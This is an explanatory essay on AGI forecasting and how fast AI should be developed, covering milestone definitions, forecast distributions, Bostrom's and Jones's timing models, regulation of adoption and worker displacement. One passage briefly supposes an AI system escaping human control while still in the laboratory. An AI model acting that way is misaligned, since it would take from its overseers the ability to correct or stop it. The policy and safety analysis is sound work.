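# The speed of AI development as a policy question, and whether AGI could arrive within a year

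## What is being forecast, and why speed is a separate question from arrival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several large companies are trying to build it. Some forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, while others expect it much later or doubt the measurements behind the early dates. Lawmakers, employers and workers have to make decisions before anyone knows who is right. For many of these decisions, when AGI first exists matters less than how quickly AI changes before and after.

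The claim that AGI could arrive within a year can mean different things, depending on which abilities count as AGI, whether "arrive" refers to a system in a company's laboratory or to a changed economy, what probability "could" implies, and whether the claim assumes that anybody will slow development in the meantime. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may be predicting when they talk about AI "timelines", including the first system with some stated ability, the first large effect in the physical world, the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still give dates years apart if they have different events in mind.

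### The milestones

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. Its preferred definition is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others are based on the independent pursuit of complex goals, or on scores in tests adapted from human psychology. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, the first such "human-level" system will already be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models are.

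Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every possible task came 69 years before the median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Some of that gap may reflect the time needed to deploy machines. But a machine that did every task better than people could do nearly every job, so the difference between the two questions seems too small to explain a 69-year gap.

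For this reason, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly dropped the word AGI in favour of narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives technical versions of these milestones. Two later updates, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), give plainer ones.

| Term | Plain meaning | A more exact version |
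|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone is as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Using 1% of the computing power, the AI picks and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers equal to the company's best; it is also an Automated Coder |
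| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| AGI | AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work | No agreed test |
| Transformative AI | AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution | Often, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth |

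In plain terms, Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher are both defined by a forced choice between using only machines and using only people. A company that can have both will usually want both, so it could pass the Automated Coder milestone with its whole engineering staff still employed and useful. The milestone is therefore weaker than "AI replaces programmers" suggests. The wording for researchers has also changed. In the 2025 model's description, a Superhuman AI Researcher makes all human researchers obsolete, which is a stronger condition than being chosen over them in a forced choice.

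Forecasters single out AI research because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI and progress may speed up as a result. Skill at AI research does not guarantee skill at everything else, though, and the forecasters describe their model's step from one to the other as very rough. Top-Expert-Dominating AI covers only work that people can do at a computer, which excludes nursing and plumbing. Transformative AI is the only one of these terms defined by effects rather than abilities. A cheap system somewhat short of AGI might transform an economy more than an AGI that never left its laboratory.

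AI in December 2026 is strong but uneven. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force, moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced original designs for three working electronic devices, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language in 30 hours. Yet METR (2026), which tests AI models, thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that this model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the version released in September rated that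 model well below the company's own researchers and engineers. One weakness is judgement. When METR gave an earlier model in the series an open-ended research task in June 2026, it made poor choices about which measures of success to aim at and which information to put first.

### From a first system to a changed society

Even with the milestone fixed, "arrival" can refer to different points in a long process. Sarma and colleagues divide it into three stages. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products or ways of working incorporate that capability. Societal transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

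Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its effects. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right if fifteen years pass between a working system and a visible change in the job market.

Gaps of that size have happened before. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will follow this precedent closely. A company can distribute software to the whole world almost at once, as ChatGPT showed when it gained 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Labour statistics are needed to measure the actual lag. "AGI within a year" is nearly always a claim about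 the first stage. It could come true without most people noticing, since a company may hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons.

Different policies need to be timed to different stages of AI development. The timing of security measures has to depend on capability, because a system that can find security flaws or help design a pathogen is dangerous before many people use it, and may well appear before AGI. Sarma and colleagues hold that labour and education policy can wait until economic effects appear, which gives policymakers more time to observe and adjust. This assumes that change will be slow enough to leave time to respond once those effects are visible. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and the lead time they believed they had.

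### How to read a forecast

Nobody can know exactly when a milestone will be reached, so careful forecasters spread their probability over many dates. Their median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. They give it a 10% chance of happening by their 10th percentile date and a 90% chance by their 90th, and a wider gap between those dates means they are less certain. The mode is the single most likely year, which may be far from the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named *AI 2027* after their modal year, and afterwards had to add a note explaining that their medians were somewhat later.

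Here are two invented forecasts for the same milestone. Both have a median of three years from now.

| Time from now | Forecast A: chance in this period | Forecast A: running total | Forecast B: chance in this period | Forecast B: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 2 years | 20% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 to 3 years | 14% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 5 years | 15% | 65% | 50% | 100% |
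| 5 to 10 years | 17% | 82% | 0% | 100% |
| Later or never | 18% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Forecast A gives the milestone about one chance in six of arriving within a year, even though its median is three years away. Half of the probability falls in the first three years, an average of nearly 17% a year. A forecaster who puts the first year close to zero needs a positive reason to rule that year out, as whoever made forecast B presumably has. Someone who hears only "the median is three years" cannot tell A from B, though A calls for an emergency plan this year and B does not. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that where AI growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties about the rate grow so quickly that a median may be of little use for decisions.

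Suppose a year passes, the milestone does not arrive, and there is no other new information. Forecast A's remaining 84% of probability is then rescaled to 100%, so the chance of arrival in the coming year rises to 20/84, or about 24%, and the new median is again roughly three years away. A forecast whose median moves back a year every year is therefore not necessarily flawed, though a critic may fairly ask how many such years the forecaster would accept before rejecting it.

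Many forecasts are also conditional. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* the forecasters admit they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for government action to slow AI down. Their published notes implied that the dates did, but some forecasters had assumed the opposite. They decided that all dates from then on would be conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The November update by Lifland and colleagues similarly assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

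Such a forecast gives the chance of AGI if there is no slowdown, which is different from the overall chance. Suppose the 16% in forecast A is conditional in this way, and there is one chance in four of a slowdown that would cut the first-year figure to 4%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 4% = 13%. The difference is small here, but people who confuse the two figures can end up arguing in a circle. A conditional forecast cannot show that slowing AI down is futile because AGI is coming anyway, since the forecaster has assumed there will be no slowdown. It can supply one half of a comparison. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to supply the other half by estimating how the dates would move under different policies. They point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% chance alone about whether any particular action would change it.

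### Level and rate

The level of AI capability is what AI can do at a given time, and the rate is how quickly that level rises. AI could reach the same level, such as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, in one year or in fifteen, depending on the rate. Forecasters often express the rate as a multiple of the pace in an earlier period, so at 2x, AI progresses as much in one year as it previously did in two.

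The rate of AI progress matters in its own right because people need a minimum amount of time to respond. A legislature has to draft, debate and pass a law, and then an agency has to hire people who can enforce it. A university degree takes three or four years. Workers in a shrinking occupation have to find out which others are growing, retrain and perhaps move house. AI keeps advancing in the meantime. A law that takes two years to pass will apply to AI that is two years ahead of the systems that prompted it, or four years ahead at the old pace if the pace has doubled. Governments can shrink that gap by slowing AI or, up to a point, by responding faster.

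Fast AI development already puts some time pressure on safety testing. METR had ten business days of access to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and another ten for Claude Opus 5.5, and it published the two evaluations three weeks apart in September 2026. A third evaluation, of Claude Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November and was based on observations from 23 September. In June, METR's hardest software tasks had not been hard enough to set an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, and making harder ones takes time. The annual *International AI Safety Report* also needed two interim updates in late 2025 because capabilities had advanced too quickly for its yearly cycle. None of this proves that ten business days is too short, and a company could choose to allow a month. But each extra week of testing is a greater competitive disadvantage when rivals release new models every few weeks.

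People's views about the level of AI capability need not settle their views about the rate of progress. Someone who thinks AGI would be very good can still want it to come over fifteen years instead of one, so that schools and courts can keep up, and a person who thinks AGI is impossible can still worry about AI taking over a quarter of office work in eighteen months. Genewein and colleagues describe a sceptical alternative in which AGI turns out to be a "normal technology". This view also assumes a rate, since it holds that the effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt. Slower progress doesn't by itself make a system that can help design a weapon less dangerous; somebody has to use the extra time to prepare.

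The date AGI arrives also doesn't determine how fast AI improves afterward. The AI Futures Model separates the time until a milestone from "takeoff", the time from that milestone to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some of its simulations takeoff lasts months, and in others it stalls until more computing power becomes available. Early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff in the model, but Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, is not sure this is correct. Kokotajlo suggests that if AGI comes late, the world will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. If so, people who expect AGI to be decades away have no particular reason to expect a gradual takeoff.

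## The argument that transformative AI need not arrive quickly

Some people who expect great things from AI still see no reason to hurry. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When transformative AI arrives depends on choices about money, computing power, staff and rules.
2. Most of its benefits would still be there if it came some years later.
3. Haste makes some harms more likely that nobody could undo afterwards.
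4. So anyone who wants transformative AI quickly has to justify the speed as well as the technology.

The conclusion is weaker than a call for a pause, and it allows that there may be a good reason to move quickly. The main candidate is that people are dying of things AI might cure. Much of the dispute is about how much weight this reason deserves, and several writers have tried to settle that with calculations.

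*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an early source by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, addressed people who already feared that AI might kill everyone. Many of them had worked for years on designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. Grace thought this was a double standard, since persuading people to hold back is far from obviously harder than building a safe machine capable of taking over the world. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, but thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved serious thought.

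Chan, Padarath and colleagues write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that it is unclear whether faster AI progress would be good overall, because safety research and human institutions may not speed up with it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), calling the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

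### Whether anyone can choose the date

Genewein and colleagues split the growth of AI's inputs into three parts. Each year over the past decade, spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, the computing power a dollar buys about 1.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Together, these multiply "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by about eleven each year.

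Companies choose how much they spend, and holding spending level would slow AI without stopping it. By the same arithmetic, effective compute would then grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of just under three. The slowdown would probably be greater than that, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same expensive computers.

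Rules can also slow a technology. Grace lists technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of food. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume.

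None of these cases is a close match for AI, which has far more money behind it than penicillin had in the 1930s. One of Grace's examples is an American ban, lasting from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that a government can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that doing so can be a terrible idea.

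A further difficulty is that nobody controls the date alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that technical difficulty and competition between companies largely determine when AGI becomes possible, and many people object that rivals would not slow down. Grace answers that even a partial or temporary slowdown can be useful. Funders can move money to other kinds of research, laboratories can agree in advance on conditions for stopping an experiment, and governments can restrict the supply of chips. Each measure might delay AGI by months or years. The premise is true in the limited sense that the date depends on many people's decisions, including current decisions to spend more.

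### What waiting costs

Humanity could still enjoy the benefits of transformative AI if it arrived later, but many individuals would die before then. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. He expects a superintelligence that did what people wanted to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so an earlier arrival could save people who would die during a delay. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal. A surgeon who postpones the operation to improve the technique has to take into account the patients who die waiting.

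Waiting does the most harm to people who are already badly off. The old and the sick have less time left, and the poor have more to gain from abundance. Bostrom notes that average remaining life expectancy is lower in poor countries than in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations. If a healthy, prosperous forty-year-old asks for ten more years of caution, part of the harm from that delay would fall on other people.

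A delay may also harm people without making AI safer. A government might impose a pause too early, leading people to decide it was pointless and reject a later one that would have helped. Work might move into military programmes or to countries that take less care. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended, giving society no chance to get used to intermediate systems. Bostrom lists all these dangers, along with the possibility that a temporary pause becomes permanent. Meanwhile, existing AI would continue to pose risks that better AI might have countered.

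The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks extra time would have been useless in 2023 but is useful now.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that AI, once it arrives, would prevent every death, and that only people now alive count. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or roughly 0.75%, die each year, and a one-year delay would mean one more year of those deaths. If safety work during that year cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.75 percentage points, it would save as many lives on average as the delay loses.

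The exact figure is a little lower when the risk of catastrophe is high, because AI saves nobody if its launch goes wrong. At a 20% risk, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.6 percentage points.

How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly safety work runs into diminishing returns. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 10% and each year of delay removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the first year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, to 8%. The next five years cut it by 1.6, 1.28, 1.02, 0.82 and 0.66 points. Only the first five years reduce the risk enough to justify the lives lost by waiting. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions, which are all invented for illustration.

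| Assumption | Break-even cut in risk per year of delay | Years of delay worth having |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents every death; only people now alive count | 0.75 points | 5 |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.38 points | 8 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.08 points | 15 |
| AI prevents every death but gives each person saved only 10 more years, while a catastrophe costs each victim 40 | 0.19 points | 11 |
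| AI prevents every death; future people, ten times as many as are now alive, also count | 0.07 points | 16 |
| As in the row above, and each year of waiting adds a 0.1% risk of extinction that AI would have removed | 0.17 points | 12 |

The rate of safety progress matters as much as any of these assumptions. If a year's work removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk, the first year would cut the risk from 10% to 9.5%. That reduction of half a percentage point is below the break-even figure in the top row, so even one year of delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

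A slow roll-out of AI's medical benefits does not by itself reduce the number of lives lost to delay. If new treatments took ten years to reach everybody, a year's delay would push the whole process back a year, and the total loss would still be about one year's deaths. The loss would be smaller only if AI ended up preventing fewer deaths, or if people found the same cures without it.

Future people make such a difference because extinction would prevent all of them from living, whereas a year's delay would do them very little harm. But waiting forever is not in their interests, because something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs only the risk of extinction from AGI and the risk of extinction from other causes. In this model, the best time to launch AGI is when another year of safety work would improve the odds of survival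 by the same proportion as a year's exposure to other dangers would worsen them. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's own calculations count expected years of life rather than lives. The simplest compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

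This is a reply to people who never want to build superintelligence. It gives little reason not to wait five years, since everyone who lived through the wait could still have the 1,400 years.

A second model therefore lets the launch date vary. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, set at 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety work proceeds, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). A person's expected remaining years of life are then

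*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁

The first term is the time a person can expect to live during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well, and then by the 1,400 years that follow. *E*(*t*) is highest at

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln( *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) )

If this formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Equivalently, the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that threshold is about 19%. The algebra is sound, so readers who are shocked that anybody would launch at those odds are reacting to the assumptions.

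*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times for a range of cases:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

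Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast. If it hardly improves, waiting does little to lower the risk, and people die of other causes in the meantime.

These results favour haste partly because of an assumption unrelated to ethics, a constant death rate of 1/40. This rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people die in the first year, more than three times the actual 0.75%. Real deaths come later because most people alive today are not old. With the actual rate in the formula, the 19% threshold drops to about 6%, and the best wait for a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about eleven years. The death rate of people now alive would rise gradually as they aged, which would shorten that wait somewhat, but it would still last years.

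The best launch date also depends on how much very distant years count. Bostrom tries a 3% annual discount, which makes a year of life count for less the later it comes. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it a year, the discount changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice becomes never to launch. Assuming that life after AI is twice as good as life now makes the best dates earlier again.

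Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely. It comes from a more elaborate version of the model, in which safety work removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk per year before AGI exists. Once researchers can study the real system and use it as an assistant, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the following year, then drops back. In one case, where AGI is five years away by default and the starting risk is 20%, a planner who could shorten the wait should get AGI immediately and deploy it after a pause of 1.3 years.

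This directly challenges the argument against hurry, but Bostrom assumes the jump in safety progress rather than measuring it. If researchers could learn nearly as much from today's models, the reason for rushing towards AGI would mostly disappear. The plan also depends on somebody pausing at the end. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead over rivals to pause, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which is shorter than the pause in his own example. He adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

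### Wealth is a weaker reason for haste than health

AI might also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones has studied how large a risk of extinction that could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by a proportion *g* each year it runs, with a probability *δ* each year of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of *e*^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*^(−*δT*). The best time to switch the AI off is when

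*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, *c*. It equals *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*), where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing someone gets from consuming *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from consuming a little more. Another year of AI brings a gain of *g* in consumption and a chance *δ* of losing something worth *v*, so it is worthwhile as long as *δv* is smaller than *g*. For the average American, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at $40,000, which makes *v* about 6.

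Suppose the AI brings 10% growth a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio *g*/*δ* is 10, so people should run it until they are rich enough for *v* to climb from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, *v* rises slowly, so people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, which is already below *v*, and the average American should never switch the AI on. Jones made up the 1% and 2% for illustration, so the large difference between the results is more informative than either result.

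In this model, poorer people should accept more risk. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average has a *v* of 2.5 and would rationally take the 2% yearly gamble that the average American refuses. This supports the claim that a slowdown chosen by rich countries may not suit everyone else.

Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI or not, with all the risk of extinction arriving at once. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

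| What AI brings | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, no effect on death rates | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption, no effect on death rates | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because a person can enjoy only so much of it. Longer life justifies a large risk because lower mortality and extinction risk are, in Jones's words, "in the same units". Anyone arguing for haste should therefore rely mainly on medicine, and must show that advanced AI would cut death rates and that narrower medical tools could not do the same.

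In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI doesn't reduce death rates. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation benefits from the longer lives. But this calculation compares adopting AI only with never adopting it. If the same medicine could come ten years later at a lower risk, nearly all of those future people would still receive it. Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall may be best. Houlden (2024) extends *The A.I. Dilemma* to let society pause first and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, finds cases in which some pause is optimal.

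### Harm that nobody can undo

Launching transformative AI could cause irreversible harm, but so could waiting, because people may die before a cure arrives. The case for caution seems to rest instead on the fact that a society may be unable to undo a launch, but can usually still launch after a pause unless the pause becomes a permanent ban.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out what such an option is worth. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be stuck with it. As a real example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to remove language models even after discovering that they harm learning.

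Society does not know at first whether a disaster is coming, but grows more confident with each quiet year. Sector *i* should adopt the new technology once

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × ( *Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ*ᵢ − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) )

The left-hand side is the immediate gain in output, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. The right-hand side is the expected loss from being stuck. It multiplies the probability that a disaster lies ahead (*μ*), the yearly rate at which it would strike if so (*λ*) and the probability that the sector could not switch back (*η*) by the cost of being stuck for good. That cost is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage, *δ*ᵢ, exceeds the new technology's output. Both parts depend on the discount rate, *ρ*, and on how quickly each technology improves, *g*ₒ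 and *g*ₙ.

Acemoglu and Lensman give the disaster a 20% starting probability and assume that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, its probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60.

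Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This seems counterintuitive, but damage grows with the technology's power, and the formula adds up that growing damage forever. With a discount rate of 4%, the total is about 71 times the first year's damage if growth is 2.6%, and 500 times if growth is 3.8%. Where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

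The 40- and 60-year figures are a poor guide to AGI. In this example, the two technologies start out equally good, and at the slower of the two growth rates the new one is only about 13% better after 20 years, so there is little to gain from adopting it early. The model also works only if the new technology's growth rate is below the discount rate, which excludes the 10% growth that Jones considers. Finally, in the model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, an early trial in a few sectors would be better than general delay, as Acemoglu and Lensman recognise.

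Their model is also about adoption rather than invention. It could support building AI quickly but introducing it slowly, starting where mistakes would do the least damage. Slow adoption would not protect against a system that could escape human control while still in the laboratory, because that danger arises before adoption begins.

### Who has to justify the speed

A company that deploys AI collects the profits but pays for only part of the damage if something goes wrong. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies therefore adopt the new technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order, because a use that is disastrous for society can be profitable for its owner. A tax adjusted to each sector could correct this, as could a rule that kept the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until experience had shown it to be reasonably safe. The model is the best support for asking people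 to justify speed, because the present pace is a result of competition and there is no reason to expect that to be the pace the public would choose.

Häggström objects partly to that missing choice in Bostrom's argument. He thinks most people would be appalled at the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. They also care about their descendants and humanity's survival, which Bostrom's main calculations leave out. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström replies that a writer is responsible for which half of a question he publishes first. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper answers that concern for existing people may be one component of a sound ethics, and that it is worth working out what each component implies.

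Requiring consent need not delay AI. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he settles for a solid majority. That majority might include many old, ill or poor people who prefer the gamble. People who ask for more time should also explain to them how they would use it, because in every model here that weighs safety progress against deaths, a delay that doesn't make AI safer only leads to more deaths.

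## How the speed of change affects workers: economic models and past shocks

A slower arrival could help the people whose jobs AI takes over, even if nobody used the extra time to make AI safer. Suppose AI will eventually do half the work of some occupation. The occupation ends up the same size whether that takes two years or twenty, but twenty years gives workers more time to retire, retrain, save or move house.

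### An occupation that halves

In a hypothetical occupation with 1,000,000 workers, 4% retire, change careers or leave for other ordinary reasons each year, and employers hire the same number to replace them. Then AI halves the demand for the occupation's work.

If the fall takes 20 years, demand shrinks by about 3.4% a year, which is less than the 4% of workers who leave anyway, so employers can get down to 500,000 without dismissing anybody. If it takes five years, a complete hiring freeze still leaves 1,000,000 × 0.96⁵ ≈ 815,000 workers, and employers have to dismiss about 315,000. If it takes two years, the number is about 422,000. These figures are for dismissals made all at once at the end of the period. If employers made steady cuts over the five years instead, they would dismiss about 345,000, because some of the people dismissed early would have left later anyway.

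The 4% rate is roughly in line with estimates for the United States. Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* (2024) estimates that workers left routine jobs hit by automation at 2.7% a year and industries hit by Chinese imports at 1.8% a year. Retirement and the arrival of new generations of workers add about 2 percentage points to each rate.

Slow change has a drawback too, because it leaves fewer openings for young people. This occupation would normally hire 800,000 newcomers over 20 years, but on the 20-year path it hires about 87,000. On the five-year path it hires nobody at first and then 20,000 a year, for a total of 300,000 over the same two decades. The slow path therefore spares 315,000 established workers from dismissal but offers newcomers 213,000 fewer openings. That is probably a good trade-off, since a twenty-year-old can train for something else more easily than a fifty-year-old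 can. But a bad start can do lasting harm, and *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* discusses evidence that people who enter the labour market in a recession earn persistently less.

### Queues for new work

The people whom employers dismiss need instructors, training places, advice and vacancies, and a society cannot double its supply of these overnight. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this as a queue. The number of people who find their way into new work each year is

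*M* = *Z*(1 − *e*^(−*ρU*/*Z*))

where *U* is the number waiting, *Z* is the most the system can handle in a year, and *ρ* is the rate at which one person would get through if there were no queue. American training records put *ρ* at about 1.26 a year, or nine and a half months per person. When the number waiting equals a year's capacity, the average rises to about 17 months. When it is four times that, the average is about four years.

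Levy Yeyati compares two paths to the same final state, in which machines do 35% of the work. On the slower path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and at the peak 2.6% of the workforce loses its work each year. On the faster path, adoption takes 4.4 years and the peak is nearly 9%. If the system can handle 2.6% a year, 26% of displaced workers in the model give up and leave the labour force for good on the faster path. The benchmark is 8%, taken from a survey of displaced American workers.

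A company that automates early does not pay for lengthening the queue of displaced workers. At the peak of the slower path, each extra displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

Faster adoption also raises productivity sooner, which may outweigh the damage. In the main comparison, faster adoption breaks even if AI's remaining contribution to productivity is at least 7.2%, counting the value of free time to people who stop working. Counting only what the economy produces, the threshold is 12.0%. Levy Yeyati's optimistic scenario for the actual gain, based on OECD estimates, is 9.4%, which is above the first threshold but below the second. The result also depends heavily on the amount of automation. If machines end up doing 45% of the work instead of 35%, the first threshold rises to 9.9%.

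### Workers who cannot borrow

A year of low income does much more harm to someone without savings than to someone with savings. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) studies workers who have to wait for a chance to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and lose some of the value of their skills when they move. Their income falls and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery but can't.

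The argument holds only if workers are slow to move to other work and cannot borrow easily. If they could borrow freely, they could use loans to get through the bad years, and if they could move at once, automation might still make them poorer, but there would be no temporary dip in income for a loan to cover.

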